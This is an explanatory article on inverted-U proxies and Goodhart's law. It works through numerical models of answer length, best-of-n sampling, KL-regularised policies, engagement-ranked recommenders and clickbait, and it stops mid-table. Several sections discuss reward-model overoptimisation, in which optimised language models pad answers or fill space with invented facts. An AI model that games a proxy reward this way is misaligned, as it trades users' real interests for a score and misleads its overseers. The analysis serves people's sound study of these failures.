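# Inverted-U Proxies: Measures That Help a Goal up to a Point and Then Harm It

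## What an inverted-U proxy is

An inverted-U proxy is a measurable quantity that rises with the thing someone wants up to a certain value, beyond which a higher measurement goes with less of it. On a graph, the relation looks like an upside-down U. People rely on proxies because the things they want are hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth mentions test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Such proxies often work well enough. People adopt inverted-U proxies because they work too, as long as the measurement stays below the peak of the curve.

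The length of a chatbot's answer is a useful example. Very short answers leave things out, and longer ones cover more of the question, but beyond some length they become repetitive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen optimised language models produce very long answers even where a short one would have been better.

### Answer length in numbers

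Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer's quality is V(x) = 6x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. In a sample of answers with lengths spread evenly from 50 to 250 words, length and quality correlate at about 0.985. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 3, so each extra hundred words seems to add three points of quality. The line is an excellent fit by most ordinary standards, and it is never off by more than two thirds of a point in this sample.

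| Length (words) | True quality | Quality on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| 150 | 6.75 | 6.4 |
| 250 | 8.75 | 9.4 |
| 300 | 9 | 10.9 |
| 600 | 0 | 19.9 |
| 800 | −16 | 25.9 |

Quality peaks at 300 words, only fifty words past the longest answer in the sample. It falls back to zero at 600 words and to −16 at 800, while the fitted line keeps rising. A straight line with a positive slope has no highest point, so a search for the length with the best fitted quality always ends at the maximum length allowed. With a cap of 800 words, it picks 800, and raising the cap makes the outcome worse. A less thorough search that tried only a few lengths around 300 would have done better by chance. More data from the same range would not help a straight-line fit, because they would only confirm more precisely that the slope is 3.

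Quality here is the *target*, written V, which is what someone actually wants. Length is the *proxy*, written U, which is the measurable quantity they pursue in its place. The fitted line always rises with length, so maximising one also maximises the other. The *turning point* is the value of the proxy at which the target is highest, in this case 300 words.

Neth calls length a correlated proxy, a feature that people don't value for itself but that tends to accompany one they do. Neth also describes proxies that include only some of the features that matter, and proxies that include all of them but combine them too simply, such as by taking an unweighted sum when the true weights are unknown.

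### Three curves

Whether a proxy "has a hump" depends on what one plots, and three different plots go by much the same description.

The *observed relation* is how the target varies with the proxy across cases that nobody has altered. In the sample above, the target rises from 2.75 to 8.75 with no hump because no answer is longer than 250 words.

The *dose-response curve* shows how the target changes when someone sets the proxy to different values and leaves the rest alone. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, write it as E[Yᵃ], the average outcome if everyone received dose a, regardless of the dose each person actually received. If V(x) is the quality an answer would have when a writer sets its length to x, then V is the dose-response curve, and it peaks at 300 words, although the sample does not show this peak.

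The two can also differ in the other direction. Suppose that every answer over 200 words in the sample went to a hard question, and that answers to hard questions score four points lower at any length. Average quality then climbs to 8 at 200 words and drops to between 4 and 4.75 above that. A plot of these data would show a hump at 200 words because the longer answers all went to hard questions, but lengthening any answer in the sample, up to 300 words, would still improve it.

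Length might also have no effect on quality. Gao and colleagues describe a case where informative answers tend to be both long and good. The observed relation between length and quality then rises steeply, but the dose-response curve is flat because adding words without adding information doesn't change quality.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same gap for automatic scores of text. It aims to measure the average change in a score when one attribute, such as sentiment, changes and everything else stays the same. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts doesn't isolate that effect. If the negative texts happen to contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of typos, however much data is collected. *RATE* approximates the effect of sentiment alone by having a language model rewrite each text to the opposite sentiment, then rewrite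 the result back, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected typos should cancel out on average.

The *optimisation curve* instead plots the target against how hard someone has optimised a system for the proxy. For language models, the proxy can be the score from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's choices between outputs so that it can score new ones. OpenAI uses such scores because careful human checking of every answer costs too much. One way to optimise for the proxy is *best-of-n* sampling, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation.

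A model's *policy* is the distribution of outputs it produces, and *KL divergence* measures how far an optimised policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself step by step towards higher reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. To draw the curve, they also needed a value for the target at every stage. They took it from a larger reward model whose score, the *gold reward*, stood in for human judgement.

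In the answer-length example, suppose a model writes answers of 50 to 250 words, evenly spread, and best-of-n is applied with length as the proxy. Average quality is 6.4 with a single draw, 8.1 at n = 4 and 8.6 at n = 16, and approaches 8.75 as n grows further. There is no hump at any n, because best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model already writes. If the model is instead trained for length, and the whole range of lengths shifts upward with its spread unchanged, average quality rises until the average length reaches 300 words, then falls. Whether a hump appears can therefore depend on the optimiser, even when the proxy and the dose-response curve are the same.

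The optimisation curve can have a hump even when the dose-response curve does not. For example, longer answers might never be worse, other things equal, but a model trained for length might learn after a while to fill the space with invented facts. Quality would then rise and fall over the course of training, and shortening the answers would not fix the problem. Neth's term "proxy failure", for cases where maximising a proxy eventually lowers true utility, refers to the optimisation curve, since the horizontal axis in Neth's drawing is optimisation power.

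### Goodhart's law and where the hump fits

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the popular version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording predicts a hump. A measure can cease to be good by becoming useless, without doing any harm, and the law covers several mechanisms that have little in common beyond the disappointment. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four:

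- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds.
- Causal: the act of intervening breaks the relation, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks it. Their example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

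The length example is an extremal failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which someone fits a relation in a range where it is approximately right and then uses it in another range. One of their illustrations is a low-degree polynomial that fits well because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. In the length example, the squared term is the one that is small in the sample. If u is the length minus the sample average of 150 words, in hundreds of words, then quality is 6.75 + 3u − u². Inside the sample, u runs from −1 to 1, so the squared term never exceeds one point, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in quality. At 800 words, u is 6.5, so the linear term adds 19.5 points and the squared term subtracts 42.25.

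Extremal failures can also come from a change in regime, where a different relation applies past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. A chat window that cut off everything after 400 words would create a similar threshold for answer length. Under model insufficiency, one smooth law holds throughout, so a careful look at the curvature in the old data may give some warning, but a regime change may leave no trace in that data.

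These categories can overlap. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal failure (length indicates quality in the training data but not outside it) and causal failure (the informativeness case above). Which one applies depends on the dose-response curve, which can't be determined from the observed relation alone. In their experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell, and they expected extremal failure to be the main cause of the fall.

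### A proxy that is only noisy

Compare a proxy that equals the target plus random error: U = V + X, with X independent of V. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected target at a given proxy value u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction at the end is a positive constant, so the expected target rises with the proxy without limit. If the noise is set so that U correlates with V at 0.985, as length did with quality, the fraction is about 0.97. Each further point of proxy then raises the expected target by 0.97 points, even at extreme values. The top scorer is still the best pick, although its expected target value is a little below its score. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with their targets even though one is safe to maximise and maximising the other lowers its target to −16.

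A correlation that fades under selection also doesn't indicate an inverted U. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider a goal and an error that are both normally distributed, with the goal having the larger variance. As the selection threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks to zero, but the average goal grows without bound. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

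All of this assumes that the noise has thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze cases where such errors are more common. When the goal is confined between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed, harder selection improves the goal for a while and then stops making any difference, which they call weak Goodhart. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between the proxy and the goal turns negative among top scorers and further selection does harm, which is strong Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) arranges these cases as a progression from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

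El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the harmful case that, with a correlation of ρ, the top fraction kept should be no smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1). For a correlation of 0.985, which most people would consider very good, the limit is about 17%, which is not very selective. Noise alone can therefore bend an optimisation curve downward, but only if it is a particular kind of noise.

### What a demonstration has to show

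Calling a proxy an inverted-U proxy means claiming that the target rises as the proxy increases over one range, that the target falls as the proxy increases further, and that changes in the proxy cause both the rise and the fall.

The rise is usually easy to detect, but the fall is easy to mistake for a levelling off. For example, the curve 10.75 − 8 · 2^(0.5 − x), with x again in hundreds of words, equals the quadratic at 50, 150 and 250 words, and between those points the two never differ by more than a tenth of a point. But this curve only levels off. At 800 words its value is 10.7, while the quadratic's is −16. With any realistic scatter in the quality ratings, it would be hard to tell the two curves apart using answers of 50 to 250 words, and no statistical test for a hump can make up for the missing long answers.

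Showing that a dose causes an outcome takes more than data covering a wide range of doses. Bao and Schomaker list three conditions for recovering a dose-response curve from data in which nobody assigned the doses. The recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded dose would produce. Among people with the same measured characteristics, the dose must be unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. And every kind of person must have some chance of receiving every dose under study.

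That last condition fails easily at the extremes, where a decline would appear. Their example is efavirenz, an HIV drug, in children in Zambia and Uganda. Most of the measured blood concentrations were between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L, and some children clear the drug so slowly that very low concentrations may be impossible for them. Estimates outside that range depend on extrapolation. They propose assigning each child the nearest concentration that is realistic for that child. Applied to the length sample, this remedy would produce a roughly flat curve past 250 words, which a reader could easily mistake for a real plateau.

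An experiment that assigns lengths at random avoids most of this, but the experimenter still has to decide how to make an answer longer. Reber and colleagues point out that different rewriting instructions produce different changes, so experiments that use them measure the effects of different things. Two hundred words of worked examples and two hundred words of filler increase the proxy by the same amount, but their dose-response curves may have quite different turning points, and the curve for filler may never rise.

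## How more of a proxy can lower the target: formal models

The hump in the answer-length example comes from the choice of a quadratic formula. Most theoretical models of how a hump could arise rely on one of four mechanisms: drawbacks that outgrow benefits, a limited budget that forces trade-offs between attributes, users who continue after they would rather stop, and producers who change what they make once a platform rewards the proxy.

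### Costs that outgrow benefits

In the simplest model, the target is a benefit minus a harm, V(x) = B(x) − H(x), where x is the amount of the proxy. V rises as long as an extra unit of the proxy adds more benefit than harm, and it peaks where the added benefit equals the added harm, B′(x) = H′(x).

Suppose that the first hundred words of an answer are worth 6 points to a reader, the next hundred 3, the next 1.5 and so on. The total benefit of x hundred words is then B(x) = 12(1 − 2^(−x)). If the effort of reading takes away 1 point per hundred words, the third hundred words are worth reading, but the fourth, at 0.75 points, are not. Quality, the benefit minus the effort, peaks at 306 words, where the two have equal slopes. It is 7 at 200 words, 7.5 at 300, 7.25 at 400 and about 4 at 800, and it returns to zero at about 1,200. This decline is much gentler than the quadratic's, and raters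 would have to be very consistent to notice a difference between 200 and 400 words.

The turning point depends as much on the effort of reading as on the benefit. Halving that effort raises the turning point by 100 words. If half the readers are slow and lose 1 point per hundred words, and the other half are fast and lose a quarter of a point, average quality peaks at 373 words, though the best length is 306 words for the slow readers and 506 for the fast ones.

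A hump also requires the burden of reading to keep growing with length. If readers stop after 300 words, the rest of the answer adds no burden and the curve goes flat. If reading subtracted more than 8.3 points per hundred words, even the first word would subtract more than it added, and the curve would fall from the start.

### A budget that makes attributes compete

Harm can also come from what someone gives up to get more of the proxy. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were given a quota for the number of nails and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Number is a good guide for deciding how many machines to run, because in this example machines affect value only through the number of nails, but it is a bad guide for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes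 more nails by making them smaller.

A factory that started with a random mould might well gain from shrinking it, since the old one could have been making giant useless nails. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that real organisations rarely start with a random design. People readily agree on improvements that have no downside, so most systems end up near the Pareto frontier, where improving one thing means making another worse. Pushing for more nails can still help at that point if the factory had favoured quality too much over quantity, but eventually it goes past the best compromise between the two.

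A comment on the post gives a version with two numbers. The target is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget requires x² + y² to stay at or below 2. Suppose that x starts at 0 and y at 1.2. Raising x to 0.75 doesn't require lowering y, so the target rises from 1.2 to 1.95. That uses up the budget, and raising x further means lowering y. The target still rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1.41 when x takes up the whole budget. The target follows an inverted U, but it still ends above its starting value.

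Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when the final state is worse than the starting one, and how much worse it can get. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Their theorem needs the following:

- The person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. So is a constraint function that works like a cost, and only states within its limit are feasible.
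- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions.
- The machine eventually pushes the proxy to its highest feasible value, or up without limit if there is no highest value.
- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
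- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, utility ends up at or below any chosen level u, provided the lower bound on the unmentioned attribute is low enough for that u. Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every partial proxy. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that a machine can maximise while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

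A small example meets the conditions. Let x and y be measured relative to an even split of resources, so that the budget is x + y ≤ 0, and let V = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y). The proxy is x, which starts below its even share.

| x | y | V |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −30 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,022 |

If y can't fall below −1, the machine stops at V = −0.5, which is better than where it started. With a floor of −10, the same machine pursuing the same proxy ends at −1,022. The harm depends as much on how far the neglected attribute can fall as on the choice of proxy. If V were x + y, every trade would be one for one and no amount of x would do damage. Compactness fails in that case because equally good states extend without limit in both directions.

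The theorem covers only where the machine ends up, so utility need not rise first. In the table, V rises first because x starts at −2. From an even split it would fall immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommender, also starts where utility can rise. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, the proxy includes only the first two, and the recommender starts with high diversity and well-being. If the starting values are 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality use the whole budget. The loss stays modest because negative values also have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget again. An unlimited loss needs a budget like x + y, where lowering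 an attribute keeps freeing up resources.

One objection is that strictly increasing costs rule out any attribute lowering the cost of another. Better discussions, for example, might also make a community happier at no extra cost. Raising the proxy could then also raise the attributes it omits for a long time, and the budget would only start to matter once the easy gains were gone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this harm. If the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility, though it is hard to protect a long and partly unknown list of attributes. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy so that it contains whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resources. In the table, that would mean rewarding x up to zero and no further. The guarantee for this approach requires the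 machine to waste no resources and to work slowly compared with the revisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that consider limiting how hard a machine optimises.

### Users who keep going longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares platforms that treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform is trying to make its users happy, so none of the failures come from greed for advertising money.

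A user looks at one item after another. While the user still wants more, each item brings an average value of v and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q, so this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the user has had enough, but impulse can take over. With probability p, an item is tempting enough that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. That adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives

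expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Users know roughly what a visit is worth to them, and if its expected net utility is negative, they don't visit and both quantities drop to zero.

When q = 0.75, v = 1.5, W = 1 and p = 0, a session lasts four items and has a net utility of 2. If the platform raises p by making its content more tempting but no better, sessions grow towards six items while their net utility falls towards zero, which it reaches at p = 2/3. Any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that the people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users. There is no hump in this example because the user's utility falls from the first increase in p.

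Tempting content is often more enjoyable too, though. Suppose that v = 1.5 + p, so that value and temptation rise together.

| p | Value per item | Session length (items) | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.84 | 2.34 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 2.35 | 0 | 0 |

Net utility peaks when sessions last five items, while engagement keeps climbing until just before the user leaves for good. Utility declines because of the unwanted items at the end of each session, whose number grows faster as p approaches 1. Worse content isn't the cause, since value per item rises all the way down the table.

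If v rises by α for each unit of p, net utility is highest at p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/α), provided α is greater than W(1 − q). Here α is 1 and W(1 − q) is 0.25. If α were 0.2, the extra value would never make up for the lost time, and net utility would fall from the start.

A platform cannot detect the turning point from session lengths. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.75 makes sessions 40% longer but cuts net utility by a third. A randomised experiment would correctly show that the new content causes longer sessions, and a platform that treated session length as a measure of satisfaction would adopt the new content.

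This can also happen without an inner conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best content, it has either a higher p or a higher q combined with a lower value per item. A long series of instructional videos fits the second case when one short video would have been enough. With p = 0 and W = 1, a short video series with v = 3 and q = 0.5 holds a user for two items and is worth 4, while a drawn-out one with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 holds the user for five items and is worth 2.5.

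The same analysis gives conditions under which maximising engagement is a reasonable policy: none of the available content is very tempting in the sense of p, and all of it has about the same value per item. If p never exceeds a, and every value lies within b of some v₀, then choosing the most engaging content costs the user at most

2b · E[T] + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a),

where E[T] is the session length for the best content. With a and b both at 0.05, v₀ = 2, W = 1 and five-item sessions, the loss is at most 0.61, out of a net utility of about 5. If p can go as high as 0.5, the bound grows to 2.55, and the guarantee covers only about half of what the user could have had. These are worst cases, so the actual loss could be smaller.

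Platforms could look for the problem by asking people after a session how worthwhile it was. Kleinberg and colleagues predict the answers for content that stays the same throughout. When q is larger than p, long sessions mostly reflect real interest, and satisfaction rises with length, at least beyond some point. When p is larger, satisfaction eventually falls. With q = 0.6, p = 0.8, v = 4 and W = 1, their formula gives an average net utility of 3 for one-item sessions, 4.8 for six items, 3.6 for ten and −4.3 for twenty, because a typical twenty-item session contains only about four items that the user wanted. This rise and fall is a pattern across observed sessions, not the effect of capping their length. Cutting every session off at six items would spare many users the unwanted part but interrupt some who still wanted more.

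*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a large gap between engagement and utility even when users have no inner conflict. On each visit, a user picks one of two recommended items or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone, while niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everybody else. If one user in ten is a fan, a niche item is worth 9 to a fan. Showing a fan two niche items instead of two popular ones raises expected utility per visit from 1.9 to 9.7, but it raises the chance that the fan picks something only from 84% to nearly 100%. Engagement rises so little because it counts only whether the fan picks an item, which already happens on most visits with popular items.

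When fans of niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows those items to anyone. Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind, then goes back to popular items for users who don't seem interested. For a platform that gives future engagement a lot of weight (a discount factor of 0.99), this alternative lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. Pursuing that last 0.12% of engagement therefore lowers users' utility by about a third. For a platform that counts only the current visit, the alternative lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29%.

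### Producers who respond to the measure

All of this assumes that the available content is fixed. But once a platform ranks by engagement, creators have a reason to change what they make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, or into gaming, such as clickbait headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but gaming does so with less effort.

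In the linear example, a user's utility from an item is quality − gaming/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for gaming and α is the utility of content made with no effort. Engagement is quality + gaming. The item costs its creator quality + γ · gaming, with γ below 1. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that gives them at least zero utility, and that item's creator earns 1.

Let α = 1 and t = 5, let gaming require no effort (γ = 0), and suppose that two creators start with qualities of 0 and 0.5 and no gaming. Recommending at random gives the user an average utility of 1.25. Ranking by engagement always picks the better item and gives 1.5, so the platform's first test would look like a success. Then the creators adapt. Any creator who leaves the user with positive utility will lose to a competitor who adds slightly more clickbait, so in equilibrium gaming rises until the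 user's utility is zero. Engagement has risen from 0.5 to at least 5, while user welfare has fallen from 1.5 to 0. Welfare falls only as the creators respond, so a short test on existing content would miss the decline.

If the platform recommends at random instead, neither creator has a reason to make an effort, and the user gets α = 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when all users are alike and α is positive, welfare is always lower under engagement ranking than under random recommendation. When α is zero or negative, welfare is zero under both. Welfare never goes below zero in the model because the platform screens out anything that isn't worth the user's time, and users can judge an item before they consume it. Real clickbait works partly because users can't judge it in advance.

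The result doesn't carry over to every mix of users. An item that gives an easily annoyed user no net benefit still has some value for a more tolerant one. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user where engagement ranking beats random recommendation, and others where it does worse. For engagement ranking to win in these cases, the two types must not be too far apart in tolerance. When they are far apart, creators target one type, and competition for that type's attention works much as it does with identical users.

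In the example, making gaming harder lowers the average quality of what users consume. That average is 0.67 when gaming takes no effort, but 0.14 when it takes a tenth as much effort as quality (γ = 0.1), because creators then spend part of their effort on gaming. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that publishing a platform's ranking formula, which makes gaming easier, could raise the quality people consume. But making gaming harder raises welfare in the example, from 0 to 0.08, because when gaming takes no effort the clickbait cancels out the value of the extra quality. Both welfare figures are far below the 1 that random recommendation would give. If users vary enough, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

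Creators can also lower welfare without clickbait, by all making the same thing. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies payment schemes that pay more for more relevant content and never reduce the total payout when a creator's content becomes more relevant. Schemes that pay for exposure or engagement typically have both properties. When there is one large audience and many small ones, creators crowd into the large one, and every equilibrium loses at least 1/K of the possible welfare, where K is the number of top-ranked items that count. A scheme can recover the optimum by letting the total payment for an audience shrink once too many creators compete for it.

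### When the curve does not turn down

A proxy that differs from its target only by independent error remains safe to maximise if the target has no upper limit and the error's tail is thinner than an exponential's. The error does not have to be normally distributed.

Heavy-tailed errors do produce a hump, but they don't push the average target below its starting value. Let the target be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the error be zero except in one case in a thousand, where it is enormous. The average target is 1.5 among cases with a proxy value above 1, 2.3 with a threshold of 2, 1.9 with a threshold of 3, and only 0.1 with a threshold of 4. In 100,000 cases, about 3 have targets above 4 and 100 have enormous errors, so nearly every case selected at that threshold has an enormous error. Whenever the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the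 target's, the average target eventually falls back to its value without selection. It doesn't fall lower, because the error is independent of the target. It can fall lower only if something connects high proxy values with low target values, as the budget and the unwanted items do.

The effect of stricter selection depends heavily on whether the proxy's error is independent of the target. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, stricter selection keeps improving the average target. Removing the error from every case whose target is above 1 or below −1 makes the proxy more accurate, but the average target among top scorers then levels off at about 1 as selection tightens, because almost all of them have large errors and targets between −1 and 1.

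A target can also rise further and further above its proxy, which some people call a reverse Goodhart problem. In the answer-length example, the fitted line U = 3x + 1.9 overstates quality for long answers. A new target, V′ = 2U − V, mirrors the old one across the line. Between 50 and 250 words, V′ is as close to the line as V is. At 800 words, U is 25.9, V is −16 and V′ is 67.8, so someone who cared about V′ would get a much better result from maximising U than U indicates. In a less artificial case, someone who cares about total welfare but uses a proxy that gives less weight to gains for the well-off will find that very large gains do more good than the proxy indicates.

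One reply is that such cases are harmless and so irrelevant, since nobody worries about an outcome that beats expectations. Another is that overshooting usually has some downside, even if it is only extra effort. A student who needs a B and gets an A may have worked harder than necessary. A third reply is that two quantities that moved together in familiar conditions need some further reason to do so in unfamiliar ones, so by default one should expect the link to disappear and the target to drift back towards its average. That is a good argument against expecting a lucky surprise, but it doesn't predict a collapse either. To predict that the target will end up below its starting point, one has to know something about that particular target, such as whether it has a harmful side effect that keeps growing or a neglected attribute that can fall a long way.

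Theorems can show that a decline is possible and under what conditions, but not how often it happens. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the same rise in session length can accompany steady improvement, steady decline, or improvement followed by decline, depending on p, q and v, which the platform doesn't observe. Immorlica and colleagues tested one of their predictions, that gaming and quality tend to appear together, on survey data about tweets. They measured gaming by how angry the author was and quality by the number of favourites. In engagement-ranked feeds, the correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13. Favourites are also a form of engagement, so angry tweets might collect them without being better.

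## Why an optimiser does not stop at the turning point

A model trained for answer length does not slow down at the turning point of 300 words, because length keeps rising in the same way on both sides of it. The mathematics behind this is short and differs slightly between small training steps, policies that shift probability towards high scores, and best-of-n.

### Gradient steps

Many training methods change a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, a little at a time. Let U(θ) and V(θ) be the average proxy and the average target when the parameters are θ. The gradient ∇U points in the direction in which U rises fastest, and its length |∇U| is the rate. A small step of size η in that direction has two effects:

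change in U ≈ η |∇U|²

change in V ≈ η ∇V · ∇U

The second line contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The target peaks where this product reaches zero. ∇U is usually not zero there, so the optimiser keeps raising the proxy and the target starts to fall.

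In the answer-length example, U is the length x in hundreds of words, so its gradient is 1 everywhere, while the gradient of V = 6x − x² is 6 − 2x. Adding ten words always increases U by 0.1, but it changes the answer's quality, V, by +0.19 points at 200 words, −0.01 at 300 and −0.21 at 400.

With more than one parameter, the turning point is often not the best outcome available. Suppose each worked example in an answer adds 2 points of quality at any length. At 300 words, adding length no longer helps, but adding examples would. Training a system only for length does not reward it for adding examples.

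### Policies that favour high scores

Developers often limit how far training can move a language model. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the objective behind most such methods, which is the expected proxy score minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximises it is

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ),

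where y is an output and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 this is the starting policy, and a larger λ means harder optimisation.

A small increase in λ raises the log-probability of each output by an amount proportional to U(y) − E[U]. Outputs that score above the current average become more likely and the others less likely. The average of any quantity f therefore changes at the rate E[f · (U − E[U])], which is the covariance of f and U. Putting U and then V in place of f gives

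dE[U]/dλ = Var(U)

dE[V]/dλ = Cov(V, U).

The average proxy score keeps rising as long as the policy produces outputs with different proxy scores, because the variance of those scores is then positive. The average target rises only while its covariance with the proxy is positive, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. The variance and covariance are both calculated under the current policy, so a strong positive correlation among the starting model's outputs guarantees only that the target rises at first.

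Suppose a model writes 100-word answers 60% of the time, 300-word answers 30% of the time and 500-word answers 10% of the time. The quadratic formula for quality gives these answers scores of 5, 9 and 5.

| λ | Average length (words) | Var(U) | Average quality | Cov(V, U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.8 | 6.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | 300 | 2.5 | 6.52 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 417 | 1.5 | 6.07 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 489 | 0.2 | 5.21 | −0.4 |

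Length is growing faster at the peak than at the start, so anyone watching only the proxy would think training was going especially well.

No analysis of the proxy scores could locate the peak. If 500-word answers had a quality of 13 instead of 5, the first three columns would be the same, but average quality would rise from 7 towards 13 without falling.

### Best-of-n, worked through

Best-of-n is easier to analyse if we replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the starting model's outputs, written as a number from 0 to 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ and an average of n/(n + 1).

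Let V(u) be the average target among outputs at percentile u, and suppose that V(u) = 90u⁸(1 − u). This rises to 3.9 at u = 8/9 and falls to zero at the top. The expected target is then

E[V] = ∫ 90u⁸(1 − u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 90n / ((n + 8)(n + 9)).

| n | Expected percentile | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 2.65 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 1.10 |
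| 100 | 0.990 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

The slope of the curve has the same sign as 72 − n², so the curve peaks at about n = 8.5, and 8 and 9 draws do equally well. At n = 72 the expected target is back to exactly 1, and with more draws than that, picking an output at random would be better.

The covariance result also applies to best-of-n. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is a tilted policy with log u as the proxy and n − 1 as λ. The expected target therefore rises with n at the rate Cov(V, log u).

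Best-of-n selects outputs without changing them, so V(u) is an observed relation. A sample of the starting model's outputs is therefore enough to work out the whole optimisation curve, provided that each output has both scores and the sample includes enough outputs near the top.

A flaw among the highest-scoring outputs can matter well before n seems large. Suppose that an output's target value equals its percentile on the proxy, except that outputs in the top 1% are worthless. The expected target value is 0.49 for a single draw and 0.81 for the best of ten, but 0.36 for the best of a hundred. Someone checking random outputs would find a worthless one only about once in a hundred, but a hundred draws have a 63% chance of including at least one, in which case the output selected will be worthless.

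### Four possible shapes

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the average target can respond to harder optimisation. Each has a simple example under best-of-n:

| Their name for it | V(u) | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
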